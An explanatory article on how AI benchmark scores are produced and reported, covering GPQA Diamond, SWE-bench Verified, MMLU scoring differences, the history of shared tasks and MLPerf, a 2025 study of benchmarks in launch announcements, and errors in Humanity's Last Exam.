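# Informal benchmark conventions and the comparability of capability claims across AI developers

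## What does a benchmark score report, and when are two scores comparable?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. When companies release a new large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), they publish its benchmark scores, usually in a table alongside the scores of its predecessor and rivals. No organization sets rules for which benchmarks belong in the table or how developers must run them. Both depend mostly on reporting conventions, which are habits of choosing, running and presenting benchmarks that spread by imitation.

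Suppose one company reports 85% on a benchmark and another reports 82%. The three-point gap may come from a difference between the models or from differences in how the companies ran the test. Two scores are comparable when the gap between them reflects the models rather than how they were tested.

### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks in common use. Its parent, GPQA, has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that skilled non-experts got 34% right after more than half an hour on average with the open web, while people with or working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions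 that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a public testing package, includes a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. Only the largest, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is enough, because the shorter lifetime blurs its state's energy level by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts. A harness, the software that feeds a benchmark's tasks to a model and scores the answers, first puts the question in a prompt with an instruction, the lettered options, and a set format for giving the letter. The harness sends the prompt to the model with sampling settings, chiefly temperature, a number that governs how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. The model replies, perhaps with pages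 of reasoning that end in a letter. The harness finds the letter with a text-matching rule, checks it against the key, and scores the whole reply as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes a test in which the harness asks the model each of 198 questions five times, for a total of 990 trials. The published score is the percentage of trials in which the model answers correctly.

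GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance can noticeably affect a score. Inspect Evals lists 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a single pass, with a standard error of 3.2 points, which matches the textbook formula √(p(1−p)/n) for p = 0.717 and n = 198. The gaps between the highest scores are now smaller than that. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash one point lower, a difference of about two questions.

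Testers run even a test this simple in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts. Only two included an instruction to think step by step. The default temperatures were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

### When the model acts as an agent

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can edit code to resolve real issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, rather than choose a lettered answer. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. A model's score is the percentage of issues it resolves. OpenAI later had 93 software developers screen the tasks for faults. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting subset of 500 tasks, which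 has since become the usual version.

One of the 500 comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and pastes in the error message. The model gets this report and the codebase, but not the tests used to grade it. When the model finishes, the harness runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the original human fix and passed after it; here it checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for that input. The second set passed both before and after the human fix, and checks whether the model has broken other parts of the library. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

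The benchmark settles the beginning and the end of this process and leaves the middle open. A language model cannot open a file or run a program unaided. It needs a scaffold, which is software that lets a model work as an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows how many decisions one tester had to make:

- The scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the output and goes on. It offers a tool for running commands and two for editing files.
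- The prompt describes the issue, the tools and the budget. It also tells the model to leave the tests alone, since a sensible rewrite that renames a method could otherwise fail the hidden tests.
- The budget is 2 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache.
- The code sits in a sealed container with no network. Epoch deletes the project's later history, because the human repair is in it.
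- Sixteen tasks do not run reliably on Epoch's machines, so Epoch scores 484 instead of 500.

In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

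### The score as a function

All of this fits in one line:

S = f(m, T, p, s, a, b, n, r)

The score S depends on the model m, the task set T, the prompt p, the sampling settings s, the scaffold a (absent in a plain GPQA run), the computing budget b, the number of trials n and the scoring rule r. Developers' tables usually give only m and T beside the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results on 22,235 models from leaderboards, papers and harness logs in 31 formats. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% the platform that had served the model. The platform matters because a product name does not fully specify m. Two hosting companies can run the same model with different length limits, or in a compressed form.

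Now write x for everything except the model and the tasks. The difference between two published scores splits into two parts:

f(m₁, T, x₁) − f(m₂, T, x₂) = [f(m₁, T, x₁) − f(m₂, T, x₁)] + [f(m₂, T, x₁) − f(m₂, T, x₂)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two models' scores under the same setup. The second is how much one model's score changes when the setup changes. Readers want the first, but a table that mixes sources shows the sum of the two.

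An invented example shows how large the second bracket can get even in an ordinary test. A tester asks one model ten multiple-choice questions, five times each, and later repeats the test with more tokens allowed for reasoning.

| Number of questions | Correct trials out of 5, default budget | Correct trials out of 5, larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

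The most common way to score such runs is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several attempts. On the default budget, the model is right in 31 of 50 trials, so its pass@1 is 62%. Under majority voting on the same runs, the tester scores only the most common of the five answers to each question. The three questions with three correct trials then count as correct and the two with one correct trial count as wrong, so the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%. With the larger budget, the model is right in 41 of 50 trials, so its pass@1 is 82%. A developer could print any of these three figures beside the benchmark's name. Another measure, pass@k, credits a task if any of k attempts succeeds; on the default runs, pass@5 would be 90%.

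The larger budget is an example of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Elicitation is legitimate, and too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. Done badly, it can also make a model look stronger than it is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the EU, tells testers to tune their prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. It counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Developers know their own models best and have a strong incentive to elicit them well, but a table of scores doesn't show whether they put the same effort into eliciting a rival's model.

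### Three grades of comparability

Two scores are most comparable when one tester runs both models on the same test with the same setup. Any difference between the scores then comes only from the models and chance. SWE-bench has a separate "Bash Only" ranking for this kind of comparison, alongside a general ranking that accepts any combination of model and scaffold.

Testing models "the same way" can mean using the same rule to choose their settings, rather than using identical settings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* promises identical conditions for all models, but it sets the temperature at 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for those that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value, and it lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. Evaluators disagree about how much should be held constant. The International Network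 holds that scoring must always match but that prompts and settings need not, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. Epoch AI warns that tailoring the setup to each model invites tuning to the test and makes direct comparison difficult. Equal settings suit a comparison of models under given conditions, while equal effort at elicitation suits a comparison of what each can do at its best but is much harder to verify.

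Two scores are less comparable, but the comparison is still usable, when the runs differ in ways whose effect somebody has measured or bounded. The 16 tasks missing from Epoch's runs are a clear example. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on the SWE-bench maintainers' own ranking and would score 59.8% without those tasks. Even a model that failed all 16 and solved every other task would gain only 3.2 points from the omission.

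GPQA Diamond scores are also broadly comparable across developers, at least for leading models up to 2025, even though the prompts vary. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own results. None differed significantly. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. Majority voting could have inflated the developers' figures, but Epoch found no evidence of it. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, the comparison could only have detected discrepancies of roughly four to six points, so it rules out gross inflation but is too coarse to confirm a two-point lead.

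The least comparable scores share a benchmark's name and nothing else that a reader can confirm. When Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Without that information, nobody can correct for the differences. Most pairs of scores from two developers' announcements have this problem until someone publishes the settings or reruns the test.

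### Comparability and validity

Two scores can be perfectly comparable even when the test lacks validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is named after. For example, one task in the original SWE-bench came from a report that a function in the scikit-learn library ignored one of its arguments. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. If every model is run on that task in the same way, the results will be comparable, but nearly all will be failures and they will show almost nothing about skill at repairing software. OpenAI threw out 68.3% of the tasks it examined because of this and other kinds of faults, though it acknowledges that its screening was probably overzealous.

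On GPQA Diamond, Epoch found that an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, ten percentage points below guessing, because it often failed to put its answer in the required form and the harness gave those answers no credit. Although the same rule applied to every model and the benchmark is meant to test science, part of the gap between Yi and the others came from how reliably they followed the required format.

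*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions, 198 in the case of GPQA Diamond, are only a sample of that population. Among the 22 models that NIST analysed, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The results would then support the claim that one model beats the other on GPQA Diamond, but not yet the claim that it is better at questions of this kind.

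### What a specification would contain

An evaluation specification is a written statement of everything a tester needs to run a test the same way twice. It fixes every argument of f except the model. For GPQA Diamond, it would take about a page and cover the version of the question file, the order of the options, the full prompt, the temperature and reasoning setting, the maximum reply length, the number of trials, the rule for extracting the letter, and what happens when a reply is cut off or a request fails. For SWE-bench Verified, it would also cover the scaffold and its version, the tools, the token budget, the contents of the container, network access, and any tasks left out and why. Where a second model grades the answers, as on many newer benchmarks, the specification must also include that model's name and instructions.

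On reporting, the International Network advises testers to state the uncertainty of each result, explain how they combined repeated trials, and keep full logs with the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.

Epoch's SWE-bench page and Artificial Analysis's methodology come close to this standard, but each binds only the organisation that wrote it. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on a draft of voluntary ones. A developer that lists "SWE-bench Verified" in a launch table can still choose its own scaffold, budget and number of trials.

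## How did copied benchmarks and habits take the place of written specifications?

Before today's launch tables, developers had less freedom in how they tested their systems. From the 1980s to the late 2010s, researchers in speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision often compared their systems in shared tasks. In a shared task, an organiser picks the test data, writes the rules and makes sure every entry is scored the same way. Developers of large language models moved away from that arrangement around 2020 and have mostly tested their own models since.

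### When an organiser kept the score

In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA funded several laboratories to build speech recognisers, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) organised tests to compare them. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the first round. Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN each had to process 100 recorded sentences that the bureau had chosen. The rules specified the microphone for live speakers and the spelling of the output. For example, "it's" had to be written IT+S, and Hong Kong counted as one word but Bering Strait as two.

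In that first round, each laboratory could still use its own scoring software. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, explains why that caused trouble. Carnegie Mellon's system wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's wrote San Diego as two words where the official list had one. A program that compared the text literally would have marked correct answers as errors. The bureau collected scoring programs from four laboratories, combined their best features into a single program and gave it to all the laboratories. They still ran the recognisers themselves, but on sentences the bureau chose and with a shared scorer.

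The shared scorer also had faults. In a simulation of a very poor recogniser that dropped 26.9% of words, the scoring method counted 0.16% as dropped. But the same method scored every laboratory's results.

The ImageNet challenge, a later annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, kept tighter control by withholding the test labels and scoring entries on its own server. Its organisers also had to decide what counted as a correct answer, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might show an apple too. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that they let each system name up to five objects and counted an error only if none matched the label. The organisers tried two other measures, found that all three ranked the entries in the same order, and used only the five-guess rule from 2012.

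GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE brought this model to language understanding. *SuperGLUE* (2019) limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, to stop users from fitting systems to the hidden answers by trial and error. Shared tasks of this kind still run. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (2026), a contest on commercial content in children's YouTube videos, scored 21 entries that August.

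### How testing moved to the developers

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was often too large to run on the organisers' server when a benchmark's test answers were private. OpenAI therefore reported scores on the development set, whose answers are public and which researchers normally use for tuning. It managed to submit to the official server for only three benchmarks.

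*EmbBERT* (2025) presents a language model that fits in two megabytes of memory and tests it on GLUE's public validation set instead of using the official test server. The paper's stated reasons are that the official test labels are unreleased and that earlier papers had done the same.

Testing GPT-3 also involved choices that earlier contests had not needed to regulate. Most earlier systems were trained on a benchmark's own examples. GPT-3 could attempt a task from a prompt containing an instruction or a few worked examples, so someone had to write the prompt and choose the examples. OpenAI tried different numbers of examples on the development set and kept the number that scored best. For most multiple-choice tests, it compared the per-token likelihood of each answer, but on three datasets it used another formula because it gave better development scores. On LAMBADA, where the model must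 supply the last word of a passage, OpenAI recast the task as filling in a blank. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with worked examples in that format, and 76.2% without them.

OpenAI disclosed all these choices, but they show how much of the test now depended on steps between the question and the answer that the old rules did not cover. Even the ban on using test data became hard to keep. GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, which contains many benchmark questions. OpenAI tried to filter them out, found that a bug had let some through, and judged it too expensive to train the model again.

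### How a test loses its procedure

A typical benchmark begins with a paper, a set of questions and some sample code. The code shows one way to run the test, but it may not be enough to reproduce the published results. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) checked 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate.

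Once a prominent model release reports a score on a benchmark, the next developer has to report scores on it for its own model and for its rivals. The easiest way to get a rival's score is to copy it from the rival's announcement. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) describes how Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan doesn't think Anthropic acted unreasonably, since OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores.

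The copied score may also come from a different method. OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. That run used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before it answers. The rivals' scores listed beside it came from runs without that technique. Run the same way, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

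Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google used different prompts when it compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Gemini's score of 90.04% came from a more elaborate form of chain-of-thought, while GPT-4's score came from the usual prompt of five worked examples. With the usual prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

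Testers who run dozens of benchmarks want them all in one harness, so they write a new implementation of each test. GPQA Diamond came with its own code, but Epoch AI reports that people no longer use it to run the test. Prompts can also change when they are copied. The GPQA Diamond prompt in openbench, a package from the chip company Groq, repeats the wording in OpenAI's simple-evals package but leaves out the sentence "Think step by step before answering." OpenAI published a second version of the test with its gpt-oss models, and that version uses a different prompt.

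Some of this rewriting is unavoidable. MMLU's original code reads the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. Anthropic's public interface for Claude 3 did not provide those probabilities, so Mai and Liang had every model write out its answer instead. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so they added an instruction, for Claude 3 only, to give a single letter. Both changes were sensible, and the modified test was still called MMLU.

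### Three ways to mark the same answer

In 2023 the drift became visible on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Readers noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, while the leaderboard used a harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. To investigate, Hugging Face ran both, along with a third version from HELM, Stanford University's testing package.

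All three put five worked examples before each question, and their prompts differed only in details such as the word "Choices" before the options. The large difference was in how they decided which answer the model had given:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest. It ignores every other word the model might have produced.
- HELM takes the text that the model actually produces. The model gets the point only if that text is the right letter.
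- EleutherAI's harness, as it stood in January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the harness computes as a sum of logarithms:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

The three methods can score the same question differently. Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives a probability of 0.30 to starting its reply with "The", 0.25 to A, 0.20 to B and less to C and D. The original code marks the model right, because A is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong, because the model would write "The". Now suppose the text of option A is unusually worded and has a probability of 0.02 once the letter is given, while the text of option B has 0.10. The full answers then have probabilities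 of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 for A and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 for B. If C and D are lower still, the EleutherAI harness records the answer as B and marks the model wrong.

The table gives MMLU scores, in per cent, for five of the models that Hugging Face tested.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
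| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under EleutherAI's method. It led Falcon 40B by 6.6 points in HELM but trailed it by 3.9 in the EleutherAI harness. GPT-NeoX, by contrast, gained about seven points when the harness compared full answers. When scored on answer letters, it had done little better than the 25% expected from guessing. It may have been able to identify a plausible answer but not match it to a letter.

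Slight differences in the prompts or some other detail of the code must also have affected scores, because Falcon scored 1.3 points higher in HELM than with the original code. If the prompts had been identical, HELM could not have given a higher score, since a letter that beats every other word also beats the other three letters.

EleutherAI's contributors then changed their harness to match the original method, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. An MMLU score from "the EleutherAI harness" can therefore come from either of two methods, depending on its date. Batzner and colleagues keep both the 63.7 and the 48.8 in their database as valid records of LLaMA 65B and note the difference in method.

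### Written rules in hardware testing

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models, shows that competing companies can accept detailed rules. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes two divisions. In the closed division, every entrant must use a mathematically identical model and process the data the same way, so that differences in speed come from the computer system. In the open division, entrants may change the model and the training method but must keep the dataset and the measure of quality.

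Each result is labeled with its division, so a reader knows what kind of comparison it supports. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which covers running trained models, says that open entries are generally not directly comparable with one another or with closed ones. Submitters must document how each open entry departs from the closed rules. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), which covers very small devices, says the two divisions are meant to "balance comparability and flexibility."

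MLPerf also has ways to enforce its rules. The program that feeds queries to a system during the inference test can check whether anyone has altered its code, and entrants upload their results to a public repository for review. In *MLPerf HPC* (2021), the version for scientific supercomputers, scripts check the logs and then entrants examine one another's implementations. During the review, entrants may borrow a competitor's training settings and rerun their own systems. This reduces the advantage gained from finding better settings, the hardware counterpart of unequal elicitation.

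### Why capability testing went another way

A language-model version of the closed division would fix the prompt, tools and budget and let only the model vary. Developers have not agreed on one. Explaining why requires some inference, but several obstacles are clear.

Copied benchmarks took the place of written specifications partly because formal testing takes time. MLPerf HPC's organizers finalize the rules, open a submission window and review the entries before publishing results. Chan wrote in 2024 that some laboratory released a new model every month or two. A developer that waited for the next testing round would have to delay its launch or go without scores.

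Developers also keep much of their testing private. Mai and Liang found that many had not published enough of their prompts for others to recreate them, and that most did not report using an open-source harness. The MMLU scores for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 came from internal versions that outsiders could not use. Review by competitors would expose these details before a launch. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because hardware companies compete too, and MLPerf has separate categories for systems that are not yet generally available.

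Benchmarks also become outdated. Hugging Face replaced the ones on its leaderboard after about a year, according to its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Models had reached human level on several of them, including MMLU, and some newer models showed signs of having seen the questions in training. A standard that takes a year to negotiate could be out of date by the time it is published.

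The deepest difference from MLPerf may be that a capability test loses its value when models train on its answers. Entrants in MLPerf Training are supposed to train on the published data, so publishing it does no harm. Open logs also make MLPerf easy to check, but for a test with secret questions they would reveal the questions.

### The case for informality

Supporters of the informal system can point to its low cost. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note that developers value benchmarks as a comparatively cheap and quick signal that they can check throughout a model's development. The Open LLM Leaderboard began as an internal tool of this kind, according to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. The article partly accepts the complaint that the leaderboard's tests don't reflect how people use language models, but rejects the idea that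 the ranking is useless.

Informality also lets testers replace a benchmark that is no longer useful without needing anyone's approval, and lets developers show a model at its best. For example, without Mai and Liang's extra instruction, Claude 3 would have lost points for answering in full sentences, even when its answers were correct.

The resulting scores are often roughly right, as with the GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI checked. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for a gpt-oss model on that test, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much. Chan considers specific benchmark claims in press releases almost always correct and large gaps between models believable; most of the problems involve small gaps.

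Mai and Liang ran 25 models on MMLU with HELM's standard prompts and compared the scores with those the developers had reported. The scores were often close, but all eight models available only through their developers' services scored lower than reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored higher than reported, by at most 1.8 points. The developers of the closed models may have found prompts that suited their models better, or HELM's prompts may have suited those models badly. Outsiders can't tell which without the original prompts.

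The arguments for informality are good reasons to let developers choose their methods, but much weaker reasons to leave those methods unpublished. A developer that has run a test already has the prompt and settings in its code, and publishing them would not slow the replacement of old tests or stop anyone from using the best prompt for a model. MLPerf's open division already lets participants choose their methods and requires them to document what they did.

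### Benchmarks as a form of governance

Researchers who study benchmarks as social institutions are more critical. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) calls benchmarks a "technology of governance" because rankings define what counts as good performance and put pressure on developers to conform, which can make their organisations more alike. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 110 critical publications for the European Commission's research service, argue that benchmarks help to shape the technology they are supposed to measure, because they influence how developers train and adapt their models.

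On this account, a test can become a standard because others have already used it, even if it was made for another purpose. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koch and colleagues, which found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers had come from other domains. Raji and colleagues (2021) criticised treating a score on a particular dataset as a measure of general ability. MMLU is open to that criticism because developers have used its multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects to support claims about which model is more capable overall.

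Baack and colleagues also call the benchmarks in model announcements "flexible narrative devices", because developers select and describe them to suit the story they want to tell. Most of the benchmarks in their 2025 sample appeared in only one developer's announcements. This variety seems to conflict with the idea of pressure to conform, unless the pressure applies mainly to a few famous benchmarks. Competitors and journalists can easily see when a well-known benchmark is missing from a table, but not when its prompt has changed. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. It covers announcements from a single year and leaves out technical documentation, so it can't show whether testing methods have become looser over time.

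Of the people who wrote the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, 52.3% had an industry affiliation, and for benchmarks published in 2025 the share was 64.5%. By contrast, a government bureau that was not competing set the rules for the 1987 speech tests. But "industry" is a broad category, and these figures don't show how many authors worked for the companies whose models they were testing.

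## Do AI developers report the same benchmarks?

A reader can compare the scores in two launch announcements only on the benchmarks that appear in both. To find out how often benchmarks recur, Baack and colleagues built a dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, from the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements named 231 different benchmarks.

### What the 2025 announcements contained

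The researchers picked developers that did well in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, and that appeared among the notable models in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers read the main announcement for each model and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. The announcements for 112 of the 139 models mentioned at least one. The researchers counted "HumanEval" and "HumanEval pass@1" as one test, so the dataset records which benchmarks developers named, not whether they ran them the same way. In the analysis, they counted the different sizes of a model as one release.

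A simple count of mentions would favour tests preferred by companies that release many models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked each test by a geometric mean:

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

Each test's score is the square root of the number of companies that list it multiplied by the number of releases that list it. A test that one company lists in 25 releases scores √(1 × 25) = 5, while one that five companies list in a total of ten releases scores √(5 × 10), or about 7.1. AIME 2025, taken from that year's edition of a US high-school mathematics competition, scored highest, followed closely by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

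Of the 231 tests, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. AIME 2025, the most popular test, appeared in 46.8% of releases, while the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The chance that two releases picked at random both list AIME 2025 is about 22% (0.468²), so even that test can't be used to compare nearly four-fifths of the possible pairs.

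These figures overstate how scattered the tables were, because a test that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025. The ten most listed tests each appeared in about a quarter of releases or more, so together they filled more than twice as many rows as the 89 tests that appeared only once. But the popularity ranks show that different groups of developers favoured different tests.

| Benchmark | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
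|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Two closed Western models were therefore more likely to have a reported benchmark in common than a closed Western model and an open Chinese one.

The study leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often publish more results, so two models with no common test in their announcements may still share several. One author sorted the tests by the ability they measure, though the co-authors reviewed the sorting. Relying on one person's sorting affects the findings about categories but not the counts of test names.

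### Tests that developers write themselves

With Chinese developers included, industry still supplied a larger share of benchmark authors than academia, at 43.9% compared with 39.0% overall and 49.3% compared with 33.0% for benchmarks published in 2025. Thirty-six benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own models, and about half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created.

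Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that independent benchmarks are in decline. Comparing several years' announcements would give stronger evidence, since a company can use its own new test at its next launch, while an academic test may need a year or two to become widely used. Still, a developer that writes a test chooses its tasks, and its rivals have little reason to report results on it.

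### One test under several labels

Developers also disagree about what a shared test measures. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a coding test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of release announcements presented it that way. That percentage must cover only the announcements that listed LiveCodeBench, because no test appeared in more than 46.8% of all releases. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba variously listed it under instructions, "post-training" and "text".

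A benchmark's category label can mislead anyone who compares models by category, even though it doesn't change the score. One company's "reasoning" section may contain programming problems and another's may contain science questions, so a lead in "reasoning" could just reflect the difference in subject.

### A popular test with wrong answers

A widely reported benchmark can still be flawed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects, was the ninth most popular benchmark in the 2025 data. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers.

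*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse gave 321 of the exam's questions to an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Independent specialists also took part. The literature supported about half of the official answers, and the verdict on about a fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

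Ríos attributes the errors to the organisers' preference for questions that leading models would fail. A correct answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong, so this kind of filter tends to keep faulty questions.

The exam's creators, Phan and colleagues, later ran their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count. They estimate 15.4% for the whole public set. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible official answers for 16 of 99 physics questions, but the sample wasn't random because the questions were chosen for requiring several steps of reasoning.

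Developers kept using the exam after FutureHouse criticized it. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse's review, when only about five months of the year remained. This share doesn't show how fast the exam would have spread without the review.

When every developer uses the same version, faulty questions mainly lower the highest score a model can honestly earn. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right gets about 85%. A bigger problem for comparability is that corrected versions now exist alongside the original. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The problems it revised range from wrong answers to unclear notation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the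 corrected version. Most of the team works for Alibaba, whose models compete on the exam, but the data are public, so anyone can inspect the revisions. Comparing one model's score on the corrected version with another's on the original could show a lead of several points even if the models are equally capable.

### How a table of true numbers can mislead

Suppose a careful tester runs two invented models on six tests with the same setup.

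| Test | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 86 | +4 |
| Science | 84 | 86 | −2 |
| Coding | 70 | 75 | −5 |
| Web browsing | 66 | 61 | +5 |
| Long documents | 78 | 81 | −3 |
| Images | 73 | 72 | +1 |
| Average | 76.8 | 76.8 | 0 |

The two models have the same average score across the six tests. Model A's developer reports only the mathematics, web browsing and image tests, where A averages 76.3 and B averages 73.0. Model B's developer reports only the other three, where B averages 80.7 and A averages 77.3. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model scores higher on every test in its table, with an average lead of 3.3 points.

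The effect is larger when the gap between models varies more from test to test. If two models are equal overall and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 4 points across tests, a developer that reports only its best three of six tests will show an average lead of about 2.8 points. Choosing from more tests can produce a larger lead.

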